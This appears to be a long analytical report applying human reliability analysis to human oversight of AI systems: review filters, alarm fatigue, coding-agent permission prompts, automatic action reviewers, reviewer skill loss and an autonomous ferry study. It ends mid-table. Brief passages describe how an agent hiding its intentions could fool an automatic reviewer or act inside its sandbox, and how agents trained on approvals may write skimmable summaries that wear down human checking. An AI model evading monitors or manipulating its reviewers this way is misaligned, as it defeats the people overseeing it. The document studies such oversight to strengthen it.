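Crack inspectors can use a detection curve for years because steel keeps cracking in much the same way. But Campbell and colleagues had to abandon one part of their trial after 11 inspectors because rust had covered the cracks. An organisation that replaces its AI model every few months should expect its curves to go out of date at least as often. It needs to retest reviewers with planted errors typical of the new model, because errors copied from the old one would measure how well people catch mistakes the AI may no longer make.

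## Does it help when an automatic system picks the cases for human review?

Reviewers who don't have time to read everything can let software choose what they read. A second AI model might pick out suspicious cases, or the first AI system might state how confident it is in each answer. People then get longer for each case, but the result depends on the software as well as the reviewer:

share of errors stopped = P(software flags an error) × P(reviewer acts on a flagged error)

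### The running case with a filter

Suppose a filter flags 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. It flags 18 of the day's 20 wrong decisions, and the reviewers never see the other two. It also flags 49 of the 980 correct decisions, so the four reviewers receive 67 cases instead of 1,000 and have about 21 minutes for each instead of 86 seconds. The positive predictive value, meaning the share of flagged cases that contain an error, is 18/67, or 27%.

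Whether automatic selection works better than reading everything depends on how rushed the reviewers were. The table uses the search curve with the same illustrative values as before, a catch rate of 0.8 with unlimited time and an average of 60 seconds to find an error.

| Decisions per day | Share of errors stopped, everything reviewed | Share stopped, only flagged cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
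| 500 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 2,000 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 4,000 | 0.24 | 0.72 |

At 500 decisions a day, reviewers catch slightly fewer errors with the filter than without it, because they already have almost three minutes per decision and would catch some of the errors it overlooks. At 1,000 decisions a day, the filter helps them catch more errors only if it flags more than 76% of them. It has a much larger effect on false alarms. Reviewers who reject 10% of the correct decisions they see would reject about 5 a day instead of 98. The true number with the filter would probably be higher than 5, because flagged cases look more suspicious than most.

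Reviewers don't need 21 minutes for a check that takes two. One reviewer could handle all 67 flags at over five minutes each, while the other three spent about 69 seconds on each unflagged decision. On the search curve, this split stops 15.4 errors a day instead of 14.4. The actual gain may be even smaller, because only one in 467 unflagged decisions is wrong and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

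### When the AI makes fewer errors

If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the same filter flags 0.9 errors and 50 correct decisions a day, so under 2% of its flags are real errors. Each reviewer gets about 13 flags a day and sees a real error every four or five days.

The filter works equally well at either error rate, because a flag always multiplies the odds of an error by 18 (0.90/0.05). A flag raises those odds from 20:980 to 18:49 when the error rate is 2%, and from 1:999 to 18:999 when it is 0.1%.

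The organisation could make the filter stricter, so that it flags only the most suspicious cases. Under the signal detection model, a filter with the same sensitivity would have to flag 46% of errors instead of 90% to return to a positive predictive value of 27%. More than half the errors would then go out unreviewed. Reducing false flags without losing true ones requires a better filter.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

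The calculation so far assumes that reviewers take every flag seriously. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less often or more slowly to true alarms because many earlier ones were false. Alarm fatigue is a broader term for people becoming less responsive when they get a large number of alarms, even if many are true.

In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. In the running case, the system flags 90% of errors, and 27% of its flags are correct. If reviewers acted on 27% of flags, regardless of what was in the file, they would stop 0.9 × 0.27, or 24%, of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, a smaller share of flags would be correct,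 and reviewers who matched that share would stop 1.6% of the errors.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. At a positive predictive value of 27%, it gives the right response to 61% of flags, while ignoring every flag would be right 73% of the time. Investigating every flag is better than either if a missed error is more than 2.7 times as bad as a wasted check. Reviewers can also open the file to see whether a flag is correct, so 24% is a pessimistic forecast. The more likely danger is that they will read less carefully because the flags are so often wrong.

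A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts they got from prescribing software. Many of those alerts didn't matter for the patient concerned, so a high override rate may reflect good judgement. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found stronger evidence of fatigue in 2017. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they got in the same patient visit.

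False alarms don't always have this effect. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined alerts that warn US air traffic controllers of a possible collision. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found little sign that this made controllers neglect the true ones. Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar and can often judge the danger for themselves. An analyst should therefore consider both how often the filter is wrong and what other information reviewers have.

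### What control rooms allow

THERP has a table for operators who face several alarms at nearly the same time. It gives the probability that they fail to start the right response to any one alarm.

| Alarms close together in time | Probability of no response to a given alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 11 to 15 | 0.10 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.15 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.20 |
| More than 40 | 0.25 |

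The values depend only on the number of alarms, so they don't account for the cry-wolf effect. They also fit a queue poorly, because the reviewer can take 67 flags one at a time. They fit someone who supervises several AI agents that all ask for a decision at once. According to this table, the probability of ignoring a given request is 500 times as high with ten requests as with one.

Process plants also set limits on how many alarms each operator should receive. Under widely used industry guidance (EEMUA 191 and the standard ISA-18.2), an average of one alarm per ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, two is about the most an operator can manage, and more than ten is a flood. Reviewers in the running case get one flag every 21 minutes, which is well within the limit, so their difficulty would be the share of flags that are false.

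### Permission prompts from coding agents

AI coding agents ask the user for permission before certain actions. Each prompt is in effect an alarm, and nearly all are false alarms because most of the actions are harmless. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, accept 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). According to the later post, users face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Under plant guidance, 96 prompts over eight hours would be the maximum manageable load.

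Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't prove it. If 1% of commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject plans because of taste rather than safety.

A test with planted commands gives much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

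Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so the odds of a miss roughly quadrupled. The drop fits alarm fatigue, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. The testers had little to lose in someone else's test environment, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it was making the classifier the default. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

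Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when their overall catch rate would predict about 16. Commands that got past the classifier were therefore harder for people too, which is the kind of dependence HRA analysts look for. If either the classifier or a tester could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. If the classifier only flagged commands and someone who behaved like these testers made the decision, they would have stopped 137. A person who saw only flagged commands might well look harder, but the test didn't include that arrangement.

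None of the developers' posts gives the time people spend on each prompt. An organisation that wants to apply the search curve to its own developers would have to log that time.

Research on browser security warnings suggests that people ignore some kinds of warnings more than others. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt reported that Google Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about security certificates, but only 23% of warnings about malicious software. Certificate warnings often come from a harmless mistake by the website, so users had good reason to take them less seriously. Anthony Vance and colleagues (2018) studied habituation more directly, using eye tracking and brain imaging over several days. They found that attention to a repeated warning declined, recovered only partly overnight, and declined less when the warning's appearance kept changing. Changing the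 appearance of permission prompts might slow habituation, but it wouldn't change the share of false alarms.

### Turning the prompts off

Many developers turn the interruptions off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For any action that skips the checks, the first factor in the two-stage formula is zero, so the user's alertness makes no difference.

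Some of the shift away from checking every action may be a reasonable change in how people supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted agents more often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that some set limits in advance or review the result afterwards instead of following each step. It also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool that grants permanent permission after ten approvals could make a temporary lapse permanent.

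Developers of coding agents have begun to hand most approvals to a second AI system. Anthropic tested an early version of such a system that itself had two stages. The first stage, a quick check, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The second stage reasoned at more length about the flagged actions, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. In the two-stage formula, the first stage flagged 0.934 of the dangerous actions and the second acted on 0.889 of those, so together they stopped 0.83. The test included only 52 dangerous actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

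*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at OpenAI. In an illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. An automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and asked the user about the other 3. The user therefore gets 3 requests instead of 720, and all 3 deserve attention.

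Safety then depends almost entirely on the automatic reviewer. In tests with artificial examples, it denied 90.3% of the actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. The user would not get a prompt in either case.

### Approval fatigue as a training signal

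Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that approval fatigue can also affect the agent. Users stop reading the agent's requests closely because the requests keep interrupting their own work. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make users even less careful about later approvals.

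Anthropic's planted-command test supports the first part of this argument. The second part is a prediction, since the source is a position paper that doesn't test the loop. The prediction resembles the partly disputed finding by Wen and colleagues that training models for approval makes their wrong answers harder to catch. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus mentions work at Google DeepMind on anticipated attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

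Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval only where a decision needs human judgement, and letting software check the rest. Both measures would reduce false alarms. They also suggest that the agent finish a unit of work and present it as one batch, which reduces the number of prompts but could hide one dangerous action among many safe ones. THERP predicts ten times as many misses from inspectors who look at several items and then tick them all, so a batch should still require a separate decision on anything irreversible. Another proposal is to watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. These are easy to record, but reviewers can also get faster with practice.

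### Triage in breast screening

Automatic selection worked well in MASAI, the randomised breast-screening trial mentioned earlier, which included almost 106,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI system gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas on the images.

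Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
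| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result met their standard for being no worse, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (P = 0.031).

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. With AI support, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 1.55 were interval cancers, which surfaced between screening rounds, so sensitivity was 80.5%. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have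 caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't set out to measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

The filter never decided that nobody would look. A 44% cut from two readings leaves about 1.1 per examination, so roughly one examination in nine got a second reader and the rest got one. A cancer with a low risk score still had a chance of detection:

share of errors stopped = *f* × *c*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *c*₂

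Here *f* is the share of errors that the software flags, *c*₁ is the catch rate for flagged cases and *c*₂ is the catch rate for the rest. In the simpler two-stage model, *c*₂ is zero. The same principle applies to the version of the running case in which three reviewers check the unflagged decisions. MASAI doesn't show how much selection alone helped, because radiologists also had the AI's marks to guide them.

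### Agents that know when they may be wrong

An AI system can also select cases for review by reporting low confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. An oversight policy then determined which verdicts to accept and which to send to a clinician.

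In the earlier comparison, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach a 76% reliability target, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Working alone, they were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. At 1,000 cases a day, people would have to review 96 more cases with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5. Two agents can make the same number of errors but differ in how well their confidence separates errors from correct answers. If an agent is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, people have to read many more cases to find the same number of errors.

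The 76% target is modest, since almost a quarter of the answers may still be wrong. Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest policy on one set of cases and test it on another, which guards against choosing a policy that suits the first set only by luck. Their method can replay saved runs instead of observing people at work, so an organisation also has to supply a model of how well its reviewers perform. If that model overestimates their performance, the agent would look ready for use with too little review.

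### An assumed correction rate of 80%

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, a simulation of US food-assistance payments, assumes rather than measures its correction rates, which are 80% for flagged cases and 50% for ordinary checks without a flag.

In the simulation, the share of errors corrected is the AI's detection rate multiplied by the reviewers' correction rate, so a change in either has the same effect. If either rate drops from 80% to 60%, AI-only review brings 17 jurisdictions below the target error rate instead of 19. If either rises to 100%, the number is 21. This symmetry weakens when unflagged cases also get ordinary review, because that review may find an error the AI overlooked. Once a case has a flag, nobody searches the rest of the file, so a reviewer's failure to act on a flag is harder to recover from than the AI's failure to raise one.

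The simulation also assumes that 80% of flags are real, and that reviewers' correction rate doesn't depend on this share. At five minutes per flag, finding one real error takes a little over six minutes. If only 27% of flags were real, as in the running case, it would take almost 19 minutes, and the cry-wolf effect could also lower the correction rate. Reviewers who spend five minutes on a flag and expect it to be real should do far better than the testers who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The study leaves the question of whether they would reach 80% to pilots with real case files.

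## How does oversight change as people lose practice and drop out of the work?

Suppose the reviewers in the running case used to decide applications themselves, but now read the AI's decisions, or only the ones that a filter flags. Within minutes of switching from doing a task to only watching it, a person can lose track of what is going on, and then responds slowly when something goes wrong. Over months, they may lose the skill to judge the work at all. In the two-part model, losing track mainly raises *L*, the probability of being too late, and losing skill raises *W*, the probability of a wrong judgement when there is enough time.

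### Losing track within minutes

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both problems in process plants. Operators who run a plant by hand keep a mental picture of its current state, made up of predictions and decisions they have already worked out. The picture takes time to build, so operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Someone who has only watched has no such picture and must act on very little information if the automatic control fails. Automatic control can also compensate for a growing fault, so that the person takes over only when the fault is too large to control.

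*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* uses the term out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity for the combined loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what it means) and manual skill. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the loss of situation awareness with a navigation task. Participants worked at one of five levels of automation, from none to full, using an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules) that later failed. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, and those who had kept more control beforehand lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to a shift from active to passive processing of information.

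In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people worked on a simulated control task. They did best when the computer carried out the actions, but when it failed, people who had been leaving the actions to it recovered worse.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a meta-analysis. More automation improved routine performance but worsened performance after the automation failed. This harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An AI system that collects payslips and quotes the rules is therefore safer than one that issues a decision. This is another reason to show reviewers the evidence before the system's decision.

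Losing track matters a great deal for someone supervising an agent, but much less for someone reviewing a queue of applications, because each file can be judged without remembering the earlier ones. The server supervisor in the earlier example had 86 seconds to stop a wrong deletion and a median response time of 43 seconds, which gave a 0.11 probability of being too late. If a supervisor who has stopped following the agent needs another 30 seconds to work out what it has been doing, the median rises to 73 seconds and the probability to 0.39.

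Software developers can lose track of the code over days rather than minutes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites interviews with developers who used coding agents and had become so distant from the code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

### Losing skill over months

Bainbridge's second point was that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced, because people retrieve knowledge less easily when they use it less often. Taking over also requires more skill than usual, because something unusual has gone wrong.

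The standard synthesis of research on skill decay is a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, with 189 data points from 53 articles. After more than a year without use, performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations, which puts the average person at about the 8th percentile of performance before the break. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy, such as reviewing, than on physical ones. The 1.4 figure describes people who had stopped using the skill altogether, so a caseworker who still reads applications every day probably loses the skill more slowly.

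Airline pilots are a closer comparison, since they stay in the cockpit while the autopilot does most of the flying. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied the level of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

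*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach to landing. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total experience did. The comparison is observational, so some pilots may have practised more because they were better at it. Even so, an organisation shouldn't rely on a reviewer's 20 years of casework to protect applicants if the reviewer has spent the last two approving an AI's decisions.

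### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known study of skill loss from AI concerns colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

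The doctors' catch rate can't be calculated from this share, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctors missed. But if adenomas were equally common in both periods, the catch rate fell by about 21% in relative terms. The same relative fall in the running case would cut the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.63 and raise missed errors from 4 to 7.4 a day.

The study's main weakness is that something other than a loss of skill may explain its result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from the waiting list. They did 1,382 examinations after the AI arrived, compared with 795 before. The patients may therefore have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that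 the study has no withdrawal times, which would show how long each doctor spent looking. Without them, readers can't tell whether the doctors lost skill or spent less time searching.

Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, as one would expect if its early results were partly luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

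Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubts that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less actively on days without them. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, suggest that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job. In their reply, the Polish researchers describe their work as hypothesis-generating.

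A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens when endoscopists stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

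| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure | Odds of a detection after exposure, relative to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, although they don't rule out a smaller loss. Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. Most of the Norwegians also had around 100 or more unassisted examinations each in which to get back into practice. A count of polyps over 5 mm would also not show a decline in finding small ones.

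Analysts should therefore treat the Polish figure as a warning about reviewers who switch between working with and without AI, not as a measured rate of skill loss.

### A catch rate that falls between practice sessions

Nuclear engineers have a simple model for something that gets worse unnoticed while nobody uses it. An emergency pump stands idle until an accident and may fail in the meantime. Engineers test it at regular intervals, *T*, and repair it if necessary. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ, the pump has failed by time *t* after a test with a probability of 1 − exp(−λt). The average over the whole interval is:

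average failure probability = 1 − (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

For small values of λT this is close to λT/2, so testing twice as often roughly halves the risk.

A practice session does for a reviewer what a test and repair do for the pump. Unlike the pump, the reviewer gets worse gradually and never becomes completely useless, since some errors are obvious to anyone. Let *c₀* be the catch rate just after practice and *c_min* the level it would eventually fall to:

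catch rate after time t = c_min + (c₀ − c_min) × exp(−λt)

average miss probability = 1 − c_min − (c₀ − c_min) × (1 − exp(−λT)) / (λT)

Suppose that *c₀* is 0.8, *c_min* is 0.3 and λ is 0.1 per month, so that a reviewer loses about a tenth of the remaining advantage each month. Suppose also that one session of deciding applications without AI restores the skill completely, and that checking the AI's decisions doesn't count as practice. With 20 wrong decisions a day, the results are:

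| Months between sessions | Average miss probability | Errors missed per day, on average | Errors missed per day, just before the next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 0.41 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| No practice (eventually) | 0.70 | 14.0 | 14.0 |

A risk model that used a catch rate measured straight after training would predict 4 missed errors a day in every row.

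If all four reviewers practise in the same week every six months, the team gets steadily worse until the next session. Engineers avoid a similar problem with backup pumps by testing them at different times. If the reviewers also practise at different times, the team misses about 6.5 errors a day throughout the six months.

Nobody has measured λ for people who review AI decisions, and the 10% is a guess. The real figure could be much lower if daily review maintains part of the skill.

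### How often to practise

Practice also has a cost, because a reviewer who is practising isn't checking the AI. Pumps have the same problem if engineers have to take them out of service for a test. If a session takes a share *d* of a month, and the decisions that the reviewer would have checked go out unchecked, the loss in catch rate is roughly:

c₀ × d/T + (c₀ − c_min) × λT/2

The first term falls as sessions get further apart and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

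T = √( 2 × c₀ × d / ((c₀ − c_min) × λ) )

If a practice session takes one of the month's 21 working days, this gives a best interval of 1.2 months, or a practice day about every five weeks. The team then misses about 5.2 errors a day, including those that go out unchecked on practice days. Because of the square root, the best interval doesn't depend heavily on the guess for λ. If skill fades four times as slowly, the interval only doubles.

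Regulators of other jobs have set minimum amounts of practice, according to Gan and Gan. A US reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the previous 90 days. Seven shifts a quarter is much more than one day every five weeks, but operators work those shifts with whatever automation the job now includes. Reviewers of AI decisions could easily satisfy a similar rule by approving what the AI decided, so the rule would have to count decisions they made unaided.

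The organisation would also have to check that people practise. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

### Does practice bring the skill back?

Having people regularly practice doing the work themselves is an old and popular idea. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or on a simulator if that was impossible. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, recommends periodic manual reviews for nuclear regulators, whose slow work with long documents resembles that of the reviewers in the running case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI.

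The evidence that scheduled practice works is mostly indirect. The pilots with recent practice flew better, and the Norwegian endoscopists performed about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced. Neither study tested whether a scheduled practice day restores a lost skill, and none of these proposals includes a trial with people who review AI systems.

If a session restored only half of the lost skill, reviewers who practised monthly would miss 5.3 errors a day instead of 4.5, and those who practised every six months would miss 8.8 instead of 6.5. Frequent sessions are therefore safer when nobody knows how much skill a session restores.

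What people practise probably matters too. Bainbridge argued that this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. A reviewer who decides 250 easy applications in a day and never finds out which decisions were wrong may learn little. Practice on past cases with known answers, including examples of the errors the AI tends to make, seems more promising. It can't cover errors nobody has seen yet, and for those Bainbridge recommended training in general strategies.

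People may adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, so today's effects may be temporary. Mitchell and colleagues discuss this objection to the whole programme in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to follow as they happen. This is a good argument about people losing track of what an agent is doing, but it is weaker for lost skill, where the Norwegian trial gives the objection some support.

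### When the automatic check fails

Reviewers' unaided skill matters most when the AI that helps them stops working. Gan and Gan simulate an organisation that uses an automatic checker to help review work and chooses how much practice to pay for. The organisation anticipates the loss of skill and bears the full cost of every missed error.

With the weakest checker in the simulation, practice continues, and 86.8% of errors are caught while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With the strongest, 99.3% are caught while the checker works, but practice is no longer worth the money, and only 21.5% are caught when the checker fails after a long period of working. The strongest checker is still better on average, with 8.8% of errors missed over the long run compared with 15.0% for the weakest. But that average is not very reassuring if errors are more common during a breakdown, or if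 someone is waiting to exploit one.

Retraining doesn't help immediately. Gan and Gan model skill loss as a decline in the square of sensitivity (d′), after subtracting what an untrained person could do. Suppose that the team in the running case loses 10% of this quantity each month and that new training takes four months to help. If the team starts with an unaided catch rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, its catch rate would fall to about 0.71 after three months. To have a catch rate of 0.8 at that point, it would have to start at 0.88.

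Accepting more false alarms is a faster stopgap. In the simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%. The organisation could also stop releasing decisions until the checker is back.

### Staff who never had the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of a skill that someone once had, and calls it the easiest problem to fix in principle, by bringing back the missing practice. But a reviewer hired after the AI system arrived may never have decided an application alone, and so may have no skill for a practice day to restore. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

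In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave some an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%. The gap was largest for questions about debugging, the skill that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better in the quiz than those who had it write everything. The experiment measured what people learned in a single session, so it can't show whether those who learned less would catch up over a year.

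The evidence from colonoscopy is more hopeful. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared six endoscopists in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* and found that those who had trained with AI had better results in later examinations. The inexperienced Norwegians also showed no sign of harm. One possible reason is that the AI only marks a spot on the screen, and the trainee still has to look at it and decide, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task. If so, a new caseworker would learn more from an AI that points out relevant documents than from one that supplies the decision.

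Staff turnover could do more damage than fading skill. In the running case, each reviewer receives 5 wrong decisions a day. A reviewer with a catch rate of 0.8 misses 1 of them, and one with a catch rate of 0.3 misses 3.5. Each time someone without the skill replaces an experienced reviewer, the team misses 2.5 more errors a day, reaching a total of 14 a day once all the experienced reviewers have been replaced.

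*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes tracking what junior staff can do and giving them tasks just beyond it, even when an AI could do those tasks. A simpler version is to have recruits decide applications without AI before they review any of the AI's decisions. Suppose this training takes three months, or 63 working days, and raises a recruit's chance of catching an error from 0.3 to 0.8. If nobody checks the recruit's share of the AI's decisions during the training, about 95 more errors get through than if the recruit had started reviewing at once. Afterward, the recruit catches 2.5 more errors a day than they would have without the training, which makes up for the 95 in about 38 working days.

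## Where has human reliability analysis been applied to people supervising autonomous systems?

Researchers have applied HRA to the supervision of autonomous systems mostly in transport, where a ferry, car or aircraft largely runs itself and a person has to step in when it can't handle a situation. The fullest example is a Norwegian ferry study that measured how often operators on shore took control too late. Most other studies list factors that should affect reliability, or take their error probabilities from older methods.

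### An autonomous ferry with two boats in its path

Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, used a simulated version of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. They assumed that the ferry can avoid one boat by itself but needs an operator if two are on a collision course with it. In the test, the ferry stopped to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of another.

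The analysis began with an event sequence diagram, a flowchart of what can happen once a boat appears. It branches on how many boats are coming, whether the operator gets an alarm, and whether the operator detects the danger, takes control and steers clear. Each path ends in safety, a near miss or a collision.

A concurrent task analysis then set out what the operator and the ferry's software each have to do and where one depends on the other. For instance, an operator can't respond to an alarm that the software never sends. The analysis identified seven basic operator tasks, each with a matching error.

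| Operator's task | Error | How the experiment measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching the screens | Not watching regularly | Not tested |
| Notice an alarm | Missing it | Not tested |
| Detect the danger | Not detecting it in time | Interview |
| Press the takeover button | Pressing it too late or never | Simulator log |
| Assess the collision risk | Misjudging it | Distance to both boats at takeover |
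| Choose a way to avoid the boats | Having no proper strategy | Interview |
| Steer | Steering badly | Shortest distance to each boat afterwards |

Cheng and colleagues left out the first two errors because they told participants to keep watching and made sure they could see and hear the alarm. One would expect a bored supervisor to make these errors, so the results describe somebody who is already paying some attention.

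The 32 participants were 16 licensed navigators and 16 people who regularly played video games. They watched the ferry run itself for 5 or 30 minutes before the boats appeared, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to prevent a collision. Each participant supervised either one ferry in light traffic or three in heavy traffic, and only some got a warning to take over.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. They drew an arrow from a condition to a measure of performance only if a statistical test gave a P value below 0.05. They then filled in the tables with the fractions they had observed.

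### How often operators were too late

The time available had the clearest effect on when operators took control (P < 0.0001), followed by the warning (P = 0.007) and task complexity (P = 0.035). No operator who had 60 seconds took control too late, but with 20 seconds the result depended heavily on the other conditions.

| Time and conditions | Too late | Probability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
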